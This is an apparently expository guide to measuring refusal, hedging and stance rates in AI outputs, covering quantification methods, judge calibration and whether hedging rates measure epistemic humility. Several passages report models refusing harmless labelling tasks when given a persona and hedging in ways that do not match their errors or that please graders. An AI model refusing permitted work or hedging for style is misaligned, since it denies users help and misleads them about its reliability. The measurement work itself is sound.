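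Some checks for changed error rates need few or no new labels. A negative adjusted count is a warning sign when the validation sample is large, as in the political audit. Another check is to compare the adjusted counts from two different detectors, which should agree within the margins of error if neither detector's error rates have changed. A clear disagreement shows that at least one detector's error rates have changed. Agreement is weaker evidence that they haven't, because both detectors may misclassify the same unfamiliar texts.

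The auditor can also predict the detector's precision and compare it with a small sample of flagged items:

expected precision = sensitivity × adjusted count / flagged share

For the phrase list in the running example, the share of flagged responses that are refusals should be 0.564 × 5% / 6.4%, or 44%, if the old error rates still hold. If people read 100 random flagged responses and find only 25 refusals, those rates probably no longer hold. This check is good at detecting extra false alarms, which matter most when refusals are rare. It can miss a fall in sensitivity, because nobody reads the unflagged responses.

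To check for concept shift, an auditor can have people relabel some of the old validation items under the current rules without seeing the original labels. If many labels change, the old error rates describe a different behaviour, and the auditor needs to have the whole validation sample relabelled before using it.

An auditor who cannot label anything in the new dataset can still report how the estimate depends on the error rates. The phrase list flagged 6.4% of responses, which would give a true refusal rate of 8.1% if the false positive rate were 2%, but only 0.8% if it were 6%. If both false positive rates are plausible for the new texts, the auditor cannot tell whether refusals make up less than 1% of the responses or about 8%.

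## Estimating a rate from classifier scores

A yes/no flag doesn't show how confident the detector was. Most trained classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 before they flag anything, and an auditor can ask a language-model judge for one too. Scores can make an estimated rate more precise, but the methods that use them also depend on something staying the same between the labelled data and the new dataset.

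### What a score adds

Suppose a judge scores each response at one of three levels, and people have labelled enough responses to know how each class is spread across those levels. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 70% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Other responses | 1% | 11% | 88% |

If the judge flags both high and middle scores, its sensitivity is 92.5% and its specificity 88%, about the same as the fine-tuned judge's. With 94 labelled refusals, 106 other labelled responses and a true rate of 5%, the adjusted count has a margin of error of about ±7.3 percentage points. A method that uses all three score levels has a margin of about ±2.8 points, because few of the high scores are false alarms.

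An auditor who flagged only the high scores and computed the adjusted count would do just as well, at ±2.7 points. Most of the methods below give a similar benefit without requiring a threshold.

### Averaging calibrated scores

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often items are true cases, so that about 70% of items scored 0.7 are true cases. The average score over a dataset then equals the true rate, since 100 responses scored 0.7 contain about 70 refusals and add 70 to the sum of the scores. Researchers call this averaging method probabilistic classify and count.

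Calibration on one dataset does not carry over to another with a different true rate. Take the fine-tuned judge from the running example, and suppose a developer calibrates it on 1,000 refusals and 1,000 other responses. It flags about 926 of the refusals and 123 of the others, so a flagged response has an 88% chance of being a refusal and gets a score of 0.88. An unflagged one gets 0.08. In the dataset with 5% refusals, the judge flags 16.3% of the responses, and the average score is

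0.163 × 0.883 + 0.837 × 0.078 = 20.9%

This estimate is even further from 5% than the raw count of 16.3%. The flagged responses in this dataset get a score of 0.88, but only 28% of them are refusals.

The average is always pulled towards the true rate of the calibration set. For this judge, it rises by only 0.65 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the true rate, and it would be 17.7% for a dataset with no refusals. The average can also be too low. If the developer calibrated the judge on data with 5% refusals and used it on data with 47%, the average would be about 14%.

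Averaging the scores works if the true rate is the same in both datasets, or if the mix of texts differs but texts with the same score are equally likely to be refusals in both. That is why averaging had the smallest error in the experiment by González and colleagues where only the product category changed.

If only the true rate has changed, there is a simple repair that works like the adjusted count. In the calibration set, the average score was 82.3% for refusals and 17.7% for other responses, so the corrected rate is

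(20.9% − 17.7%) / (82.3% − 17.7%) = 5.0%

This adjusted average does not need calibrated scores. It only needs the average score within each class to be the same in both datasets.

### The Saerens iteration

In 2002, Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker proposed another correction, which adjusts the scores themselves. This is the SLD method from the experiments with product reviews. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Class Balance under Class-Prior Change by Distribution Matching* (2012) describes the steps. The auditor first assumes that the new dataset has the same true rate as the calibration set. The auditor then adjusts every score to the assumed rate, uses the average of the adjusted scores as the new assumed rate, and repeats these two steps until the rate stops changing.

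*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the adjustment for any number of classes: multiply each class's score by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescale the scores to add up to 1. With two classes, this comes to

new odds = old odds × (odds of the assumed rate / odds of the calibration rate)

A flagged response starts with a score of 0.883, which is odds of 0.883/0.117, or about 7.5. In the second round, the assumed rate of 20.9% has odds of 0.26, and the calibration rate of 50% has odds of 1. Multiplying 7.5 by 0.26/1 gives new odds of about 2, which is a score of 0.67.

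| Round | Assumed rate | Score if flagged | Score if unflagged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.883 | 0.078 | 20.9% |
| 2 | 20.9% | 0.666 | 0.022 | 12.7% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 0.523 | 0.012 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 0.443 | 0.009 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.309 | 0.005 | 5.4% |

The estimate reaches 5.0% after about twenty rounds. By then a flagged response has a score of 0.28, which matches the judge's real precision on this dataset. With two classes, the auditor can instead solve directly for the final value, which Tasche describes as more efficient.

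The final value is the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed scores most probable. If the scores take only two values, as here, it equals the adjusted count, except that it always stays between 0% and 100%. The iteration can improve on the adjusted count only when the scores distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones.

Poor calibration makes the iteration settle on the wrong rate. Suppose the same judge gave every flagged response a score of 0.95 and every unflagged one 0.05. On a balanced set, those scores would be right for a judge with a false positive rate of 5%, but this judge's rate is 12.3%. The iteration would settle at 12.5% instead of the correct 5%.

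The method also depends on prior shift. Tasche proved that it recovers the true rate under prior shift and under one looser condition. Under the looser condition, some kinds of text may become more or less common, as long as each kind changes by the same factor among refusals as among other responses. Neither condition holds if a model starts to phrase its refusals differently but not its other answers.

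### Matching the distribution of scores

A third approach compares the distribution of scores in the dataset with the distribution that each possible true rate would produce. The next table shows this comparison for the three-level judge.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted if 2% are refusals | 2.4% | 11.2% | 86.4% |
| Predicted if 5% are refusals | 4.5% | 11.6% | 84.0% |
| Predicted if 10% are refusals | 7.9% | 12.2% | 80.0% |
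| Observed in the dataset | 4.5% | 11.6% | 84.0% |

Each prediction is a weighted mixture of the two rows in the first table. In real data no mixture fits perfectly, so the auditor picks the rate whose prediction is closest to the observed shares. HDy, one of the methods that Schumacher and colleagues tested, measures closeness with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares. A related family called DyS allows other distances.

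The fit is also a check on the assumptions. Suppose the judge gave high scores to 4.5% of a new dataset and middle scores to 25%. The high scores suggest a true rate of about 5%, but at that rate only about 12% should get middle scores. No true rate fits both figures, so the texts have probably changed. A yes/no flag usually can't reveal this problem, because it gives only one figure and some true rate will usually fit it.

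Matching does not require calibrated scores, because it uses the scores each class received. The choice of bins can still matter. In one experiment, *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* distorted a classifier's scores without changing their order. At the largest distortion, a score of 0.1 became 0.94. With bins of equal width, most items then ended up in the top bin, and the errors grew. Bins that each held the same number of labelled items gave the same results as before the distortion.

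Kernel density methods replace the bins with a smooth curve by placing a small bump at the score of each labelled item. They are most useful when there are several classes, because bins for every combination of scores would need many labels. A stance detector, for example, gives each document three scores that add up to 1. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, point out that ordinary bumps extend to impossible scores, such as a probability below zero. The problem is worst for confident classifiers, whose scores lie close to 0 and 1. Their version first moves all the scores slightly towards the middle, then works with the logarithms of the ratios between them.

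### Intervals

The auditor can put an interval around any of these estimates with the bootstrap, resampling both the labelled items and the new dataset. Bayesian versions instead treat the true rate and each class's score distribution as unknown and estimate which combinations are plausible given the data, so the interval reflects the uncertainty that comes from a small labelled sample.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* introduces one such method, Precise Quantifier, which sorts the scores into eight bins by default. The researchers compared it with eleven other methods on simulated data, antibody resistance in HIV, and product and film reviews. Precise Quantifier's 90% intervals were usually the narrowest that still contained the true rate often enough, and the Saerens method with a bootstrap came second. On most of the review data, the Saerens method's point estimates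 were slightly closer to the true rate.

In the simulations, Precise Quantifier had narrower intervals than the other methods only when the labelled sample was more than half as large as the new dataset. An auditor with 200 labels and 100,000 responses is far below that ratio, so there is little reason to expect Precise Quantifier to beat the Saerens method in that case.

Moreo and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals around uncorrected estimates are unreliable. The actual coverage of these nominal 95% intervals differed from 95% by an average of 39 percentage points for the raw count and 52 for the average score. For a Bayesian version of the adjusted count, the difference was 4 points, but the intervals were wide. For the Bayesian kernel methods, it was 7 to 8 points, or about 3 after the researchers tuned the interval widths on labelled data.

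### Benchmarks

The comparison by Schumacher and colleagues covers the widest range of methods. For each of 40 datasets, they trained on samples with 5% to 90% positives and tested on samples with 0% to 90%. The table gives average errors for yes-or-no tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Raw count | 26.5 |
| Average score | 24.1 |
| Adjusted count | 13.9 |
| HDy | 11.2 |
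| Saerens iteration | 6.7 |
| DyS | 5.7 |
| Adjusted average score | 5.4 |
| Median sweep | 5.3 |
| Friedman's method | 5.1 |

The last two methods need only flags. Median sweep uses many thresholds, and Friedman's method uses one, set at the training set's true rate. If only 5% of the training examples are positive, few items score above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the adjusted count is based on few flagged items. Moving the threshold seems to solve most of that problem, and more elaborate uses of the scores added little.

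The errors are large because the researchers deliberately made the training and test rates very different, often with small training sets. These errors are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting the error of a typical audit.

The ranking of methods also varies between studies. Moreo and colleagues ranked six methods on 42 datasets, with 1 the best. On text, the two kernel methods averaged 1.9, the Saerens iteration 2.3, the adjusted count 4.1, the raw count 4.9 and the average score 5.9. The Saerens iteration may have done better here because the researchers tuned their classifiers and took care to use well-calibrated scores.

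The LeQua competitions, held in 2022 and 2024, gave researchers a shared test. *An Overview of LeQua 2024*, by Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, describes the main two-class task. Teams received 5,000 Amazon reviews, 78% of them positive, and had to estimate the share of positive reviews in 5,000 samples of 250 reviews each, with true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The organisers ranked teams by relative error, averaged over the two classes, so an estimate of 10% when the true rate is 5% counts about five times as heavily as an estimate of 50% when the true rate is 45%. This suits audits of rare behaviour. Precise Quantifier gave the narrowest reliable intervals on three LeQua datasets, though it had 2,500 labelled reviews for each sample of 250.

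In most of these tests, the researchers created prior shift by drawing texts at random within each class. The results therefore show which methods work best when only the class proportions change. The 2024 competition added a task with covariate shift, which is closer to what an auditor faces when comparing different kinds of text.

Researchers disagree about how much the classifier matters. Schumacher and colleagues found that tuning it had little effect on most yes-or-no estimates. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, proved that the maximum likelihood estimate becomes more precise as the scores predict the labels better. In his example, the true rate is 20%, the new sample has 100 items, and the score distribution of each class is known exactly. The standard error is 10.2 points if a random positive outscores a random negative 76% of the time,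 5.7 points if it does so 92% of the time, and 4.0 points with perfect labels. Both findings can hold if tuning a simple classifier did not make it much more accurate. Replacing a phrase list with a good language-model judge is a much bigger change than tuning.

### Scores from language-model judges

The two main ways to get a score from a language-model judge are to ask it to state its confidence and to read the probability it assigned to the word "yes" or "no" when it gave its label. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two scores are not interchangeable, because either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

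A stated confidence usually refers to the label the judge chose. If the judge labels a response "not a refusal" with 95% confidence, the refusal score is 0.05. If it gave every response in a dataset the same label and confidence, the average refusal score would be 0.05 even though it had flagged no refusals.

Stated confidences also cluster at a few values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that most lie between 80% and 100% and are multiples of five. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews by sentiment. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%. On three other datasets it used at most twelve different values.

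Weighting each possible digit by its probability spreads the scores out. Suppose the model writes "95" after giving the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second a 60% chance of being 5 and a 40% chance of being 0. The weighted score is 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0), or 90. This method produced between 630 and 2,227 different scores per dataset.

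The new scores were better for ranking answers but no better calibrated than confidences drawn at random. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, was 0.235 for the stated values, 0.234 for the weighted ones and 0.223 for the random ones. It was 0.283 for the probability of the label itself. Some of these tasks had many classes and were probably much harder than spotting a refusal, and newer models may be better calibrated. But with gaps of this size, a method that averages the scores, or reweights them as the Saerens iteration does, could produce a badly wrong estimate of the rate.

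Whether the scores cluster at a few values matters less for estimating a rate than whether they are calibrated. Scores that take only eight values can work about as well as scores sorted into eight bins, provided that refusals and other responses are spread differently across those values. If the classifier gives nearly every label 95% confidence, the scores add little information beyond the labels themselves.

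### Recalibrating a judge

The most direct way to recalibrate a judge is to replace each stated confidence with the share of refusals that people find among responses given that confidence. If people read 100 responses that the judge labelled "refusal, 95%" and find 40 refusals, the score becomes 0.40. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) concludes from earlier research that when stated confidences are well calibrated, the good calibration is often incidental. Good calibration on one task is therefore a poor reason to skip recalibration on another.

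*LAVA* (2025) recalibrates GPT-5 to estimate how common different causes of death are. The model lists up to five likely causes for each death and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. *LAVA* replaces the model's probabilities with fixed weights for the first to fifth choice, which can differ by confidence level. The researchers choose these weights to improve the estimated shares in the population. Any remaining probability goes to the other causes in proportion to how common they were in the training data. This pulls the estimates towards the shares in the training data, as averaging does, so it could hide a real change.

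How far an auditor can trust the recalibrated scores depends on where the labels come from. If people label a random sample of the dataset itself, recalibrating and then averaging is the same calculation as averaging within groups, and it does not depend on prior shift. For the three-level judge at a true rate of 5%, 200 such labels would be worth about 445, compared with 259 if the auditor used only the flags. But 200 random responses would contain only about ten refusals, so the auditor should merge the judge's values into two or three groups before looking at the labels.

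If the labels come from an older balanced set, the auditor has to assume prior shift and correct for the change in the true rate. With 200 such labels, the three-level judge gives the margin of ±2.8 points from the start of this section. A plain random sample of 200 responses from the new dataset gives ±3.0 points without a judge, calibration or any assumption about how the datasets differ. The plain sample is therefore the better choice for a single dataset, and the older labels are worthwhile only if the auditor can reuse them for several datasets.

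## Whether a hedging rate measures epistemic humility

The methods so far estimate what share of a model's answers contain a hedge. Even when measured perfectly, a high hedging rate is weak evidence of epistemic humility (admitting what one doesn't know), because it doesn't measure whether the hedges appear in the answers that warrant them.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences to machine learning. One of its examples is software that selected American patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost and treating cost as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their past care had cost much less than that of white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients that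 one such model selected were Black. More accurate cost records would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong thing to measure. Similarly, correcting for a detector's errors makes a hedging rate more accurate without making it a better measure of humility.

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. Four of them are especially useful here.

| Test | What a valid measure does | How a hedging rate could fail |
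|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Covers the whole concept and nothing else | It leaves out requests for missing details and counts polite softening |
| Convergent validity | Agrees with good measures of the same concept | It is high for a model that rarely admits ignorance when a question has no answer |
| Discriminant validity | Varies independently of unrelated concepts | It rises whenever answers get longer or more formal |
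| Predictive validity | Predicts related facts that it was not calculated from | Hedged answers are wrong no more often than plain ones |

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply these tests to generative AI. They recommend writing an explicit definition of the concept before building anything to measure it, a step machine-learning researchers often skip. Without one, two auditors who disagree about how humble a model is can't tell whether they define humility differently or one of them has a bad detector.

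### What epistemic humility means

*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on how language models express confidence, draws on two philosophical accounts of epistemic humility. Linda Zagzebski describes it as awareness of one's own limits combined with suitable modesty in stating beliefs. For Roberts and Wood, who emphasise restraint, a humble person avoids asserting more than they are in a position to know. On both accounts, the right amount of modesty depends on what the person knows, so starting every sentence with "perhaps" doesn't make someone especially humble.

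Epistemic humility can therefore be defined as expressing doubt that matches what the speaker does not know. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether a model is aware of anything.

An auditor still needs a way to tell what the model doesn't know. They can check which answers are wrong, or estimate the model's internal confidence, for example by asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answer changes. The two methods can disagree, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

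### Two datasets with the same hedging rate

Suppose two datasets each contain 1,000 answers to factual questions. In both, 300 answers are wrong and 300 answers contain a hedge.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging rate | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 240 of 300 (80%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Right answers with a hedge | 60 of 700 (8.6%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 80% | 30% |
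| Plain answers that are wrong | 8.6% | 30% |

A reader of dataset A could catch most of the errors by checking the hedged answers. In dataset B, an answer is equally likely to be wrong with or without a hedge, so the hedges are no more useful for finding errors than hedges added at random.

A simple measure that separates the two is

hedging gap = share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged

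The gap is 71.4 points in dataset A and zero in dataset B. A model that hedged more often when it was right would have a negative gap. Many studies report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that a random wrong answer sounds less certain than a random right one, with ties counting as half. If each answer either hedges or doesn't, the AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the gap, which gives 0.86 for dataset A and 0.50 for dataset B.

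The gap can also come from differences between subjects. Suppose a model hedges all 500 of its medical answers, of which 200 are wrong, and none of its 500 trivia answers, of which 50 are wrong. It hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, a gap of 40 points, but within each subject its hedges don't help identify the errors. Hedging on the harder subject has some value, but a fixed habit of adding disclaimers to medical answers would produce the same gap. An auditor can check whether hedges track errors within a subject by calculating the gap separately for each one.

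### How detector errors change the gap

If the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on wrong and right answers, its errors shrink the gap between the two groups just as they shrink a difference between two datasets:

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

With a detector that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the measured gap in hedging between wrong and right answers is 0.8 times the true one. In dataset A, the detector flags 74% of the wrong answers and 16.9% of the right ones, a gap of 57.1 points. Dividing by 0.8 recovers the true gap of 71.4 points. In dataset B, it flags 34% of both groups, so the gap is still zero. Detector errors unrelated to correctness can therefore hide humility, but they can create the appearance of it only by chance.

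Detector errors that are related to correctness can create a false gap in hedging rates between wrong and right answers. Suppose wrong answers tend to be longer, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of the unhedged wrong answers but only 10% of the unhedged right ones. In dataset B, it would then flag 41% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones, a 7-point gap even though both groups hedge equally often. To rule this out, the auditor has to measure the detector's error rates separately on wrong and right answers.

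### How well hedges track errors

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured the gap in five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with a key detail missing. For example, in a question about which tribe Geronimo led, they replaced his name with "this chief". They did not instruct the models to express uncertainty. Two of the researchers labelled the answers.

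The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The AUROC was 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so the hedges carried some information. But three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who trusted unhedged answers would have accepted most of the errors.

The incomplete questions are a useful test of the raw rate, because a model that lacks the key detail can often only guess. On about a third of them, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer. These are arguably the humblest responses in the study, but a count of hedged answers leaves them out. The published figures imply that, when the models did try to answer, they hedged on about 14% of complete questions and 22% of incomplete ones. An auditor who saw only these rates might conclude that the models had recognised when they were guessing.

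Hedging rose more on right answers (from 8.2% to 16.4%) than on wrong ones (from 22.3% to 27.3%, a rise that could be chance). The gap between the two rates therefore shrank from about 14 points to 11, even though hedging became more common. Some of the extra hedging on right answers may have been appropriate, because a guess warrants a hedge even when it turns out to be right. Every hedge on a right answer narrows the gap, so the gap can understate humility when many right answers are guesses.

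The labels also had to be corrected. When the two raters first labelled hedges, their agreement was only κ = 0.50. They agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and relabelling the answers. The definitions excluded "likely" and "generally", so a broader definition would give higher rates. The raters had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers later reclassified 247 replies as non-answers. Some of these contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", so counting them as wrong answers would probably have exaggerated the gap.

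*MRI-Eval* (2026), which tested four models on MRI physics and scanner operation, provides even weaker evidence. Across 5,460 free-text answers, the AUROC of hedging was about 0.50 for every model, which is chance level and the same as in dataset B. The strongest models of late 2026 may hedge more accurately, but an auditor would have to measure the gap to find out.

A model can even hedge more when it knows more. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese, in which officials often open a confident reply with a set phrase such as "this foolish minister does not know". The model's rate of uncertainty markers was 8.3% on familiar kinds of questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, where it invented answers. The researchers call this result suggestive because the comparison used seven snapshots from a single training run, but it is still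 a clear example of how a hedging rate can reflect etiquette instead of doubt.

### Agreement between wording and internal confidence

The other way to measure humility is to compare how sure an answer sounds with how sure the model is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed this score:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in an answer

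Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. Suppose a model writes "I think he was born in 1961", which readers take to mean about 60%, and 18 of the 20 repeated answers agree. Its confidence is 90%, so the wording is 30 points too cautious and the faithfulness score is 0.7. If the model instead stated a date plainly and only 60% of the repeated answers agreed, the wording would be 40 points too decisive and the score would be 0.6.

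Averaging this score over a dataset can reward a model for never hedging. Such a model scores 0.9 if its average confidence is 90%. Yona and colleagues therefore group the answers by confidence and give each group equal weight, which lowers the score for never hedging to about 0.5.

They tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models did not hedge at all, and their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge if they were uncertain, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set, but only one other score was above 0.6. The models had started to hedge, but often on answers they were confident about. These models are more than two years old. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) has since used the same score to evaluate models fine-tuned on answers with suitable hedges.

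The score depends on how people read hedges. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative, if it did so consistently. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested for this consistency with seven models and seven datasets. For each phrase, they calculated how often the answers containing it were right, then used that figure to predict accuracy on new questions. The predictions were off by an average of about 8 points within the same dataset and about 18 points on a different one. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets, with an average correlation of 0.21.

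*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* repeats this kind of test with 13 newer models and 11 datasets, using internal confidence instead of accuracy. GPT-5's average confidence when it used a phrase predicted its confidence in new sentences with that phrase to within 11 points on the same dataset, but only to within 26 points on others. Equal hedging rates on medical and legal questions could therefore reflect different amounts of doubt.

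The confidence levels behind different phrases were also similar. For GPT-5, the standard deviation across phrases was only 16% of their average confidence. For most models, the order of the phrases correlated at 0.68 or more between datasets, but plain sentences were included as one of the "phrases". Without them, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so most of the stable information was in whether a sentence hedged at all. An auditor therefore probably loses little by using a yes-or-no label, and has little reason to count "possibly" as more doubtful than "probably". Both studies prompted the models to express uncertainty, so hedges that models add unprompted may behave differently.

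### Differences between languages

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* shows that hedging rates are also hard to compare across languages. The researchers had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of certainty in seven languages, then asked seven to ten native speakers of each language how confident the model seemed. On average, Italian speakers gave a range from 47% to 69%, English speakers 39% to 61%, and Japanese speakers 34% to 60%. GPT-5 mini used different phrases in each language, so the difference may come partly from the phrases and partly from the readers.

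The researchers also compared confidence with accuracy in 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, calibration was best in English, and significantly better than in every other language except French. Calibration still varied by language after they accounted for differences in accuracy. If a model hedges 20% of its answers in both English and Japanese, an auditor cannot assume that the hedges express equal doubt or are equally reliable.

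### What raters and automatic graders reward

Developers often train models on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. If the graders favor or reject hedged answers, training can change a model's hedging rate without changing which questions it can answer correctly.

Early evidence suggested that raters disliked hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets and found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have preferred plain statements to either. A reward model trained on these datasets, which scores answers during training, showed the same pattern more strongly. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities followed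 by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86.

The measured difference in the preference datasets is small, at 0.55 points, and Zhou and colleagues found the phrases with text patterns they had developed on models' exam answers. Because only about 5% of texts match, many of the matches could be false alarms. But if the patterns have the same error rates on chosen and rejected texts, the true difference is larger than the measured one, for the same reason that detector errors shrink the hedging gap.

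A more recent experiment found the opposite preference. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) edited 96 answers to questions about images, changing phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding stock openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three language-model judges (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all gave the edited answers higher scores. GPT-5.5's average rose from 2.13 to 2.29.

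Liang and colleagues then looked at pairs of answers that language-model judges had ranked. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, a small model called LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. An auditor who compared the model's hedging rate before and after training might think it had become humbler, when it may only have learned a style the judges liked.

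The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues studied text datasets from 2023 or earlier, while Liang and colleagues studied image descriptions and newer judges. The older judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* marked uncertain answers down, so the preference may have changed as judges changed. It may also depend on the task, since "appears to be" is natural when describing a picture but odd in an answer about a capital city. Liang and colleagues also added hedges and stock openings together, so the openings may have contributed as much to the higher scores as the hedges did.

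Liang and colleagues treat the higher scores as a bias towards style, which is probably partly right. But the judges had flagged more than half of the original answers for invented details, and if the picture has no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a better answer than "there is a dog". To test whether graders reward humility, a study would have to add hedges to true and false claims separately and compare the change in scores, which neither study did.

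### When the raw rate is useful

The strongest argument for the raw hedging rate is that it's easy to measure at scale. A detector can label millions of texts, while calculating the hedging gap requires someone to check which answers are right. Opinions, forecasts and many training documents have no settled answer, so the gap can't be calculated for them.

For factual answers, the extra work is moderate. If 30% of the answers are wrong, people would have to check about 330 to find 100 wrong ones. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, and hedging as common as Sadi and colleagues found, the margin of error for the gap is about ±10 points before accounting for detector errors. That is easily precise enough to tell dataset A from dataset B, but only just precise enough to detect a gap of 14 points. An auditor can also ask the model questions with known answers, which needs little human checking,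 but the model may hedge differently on test questions than in ordinary use.

A raw rate can also reveal a change in style. If a model answers the same prompts before and after an update, and the detector's error rates stay the same, a higher rate means the model now hedges more of its answers. The rise in LLaVA's hedging is a change of this kind, which a developer would want to know about. The rate alone does not show whether the cause is more doubt, a new tone or longer answers.

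The last argument is that hedges affect how much people rely on a model, whether or not the hedges are accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested this by showing 25 people trivia questions and the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time both when the opening was plain and when it expressed certainty. When it expressed uncertainty, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

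If readers of the two example datasets behaved like this, they would accept 10% of the hedged answers and 90% of the plain ones.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 660 | 660 |
| Right answers accepted | 582 | 462 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78 | 198 |

Readers would accept the same number of answers from both datasets, as the hedging rate correctly predicts, but they would accept two and a half times as many wrong answers from dataset B.

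Readers may also learn how far to trust a model's hedges. In further experiments by Zhou and colleagues, people answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the AI. When it expressed certainty only on right answers and doubt only on wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Participants were right 76% of the time in those early rounds and 86% in the later ones, although the AI's wording was fully reliable by then. When it instead hedged five right answers early on, participants recovered and were right 98% of the time in the later rounds. Misplaced confidence therefore harmed later choices more than misplaced doubt did, at least in a trivia game with 25 people in each version.

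*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges based on the AI's own measured uncertainty. When the AI hedged wrong statements, people accepted them 15.8 points less often than without hedging, but they also accepted correct statements 18.4 points less often. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show whether the hedges helped people reject errors or only made them more cautious overall.

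## What refusal and stance rates can show about a dataset

A refusal rate depends on what people ask as well as on how the model responds. Two datasets can therefore have very different refusal rates even if the classifier makes no errors and the model treats each kind of request the same way in both. Stance rates similarly depend on the mix of topics.

### One behaviour, two refusal rates

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. An auditor has two datasets of the model's responses. In the first, 10% of the requests are harmful, and in the second, 30% are.

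| | 10% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests, as a share of all responses | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, as a share of all responses | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Refusal rate | 9.8% | 25.4% |

The total is 2.6 times as high in the 30% dataset, but the model is no more cautious there.

Refusal rates can also vary widely among harmless requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 open models three labelling tasks and told them to answer as a person with a particular identity, such as a Muslim person. On average, the models refused 1.4% of logic questions (whether one sentence follows from another), 5.6% of requests to rate politeness and 14.7% of requests to rate offensiveness. At these rates, a dataset with 80% logic questions, 10% politeness ratings and 10% offensiveness ratings would have a refusal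 rate of 3.1%. Swapping the shares of logic questions and offensiveness ratings would raise it to 12.4%.

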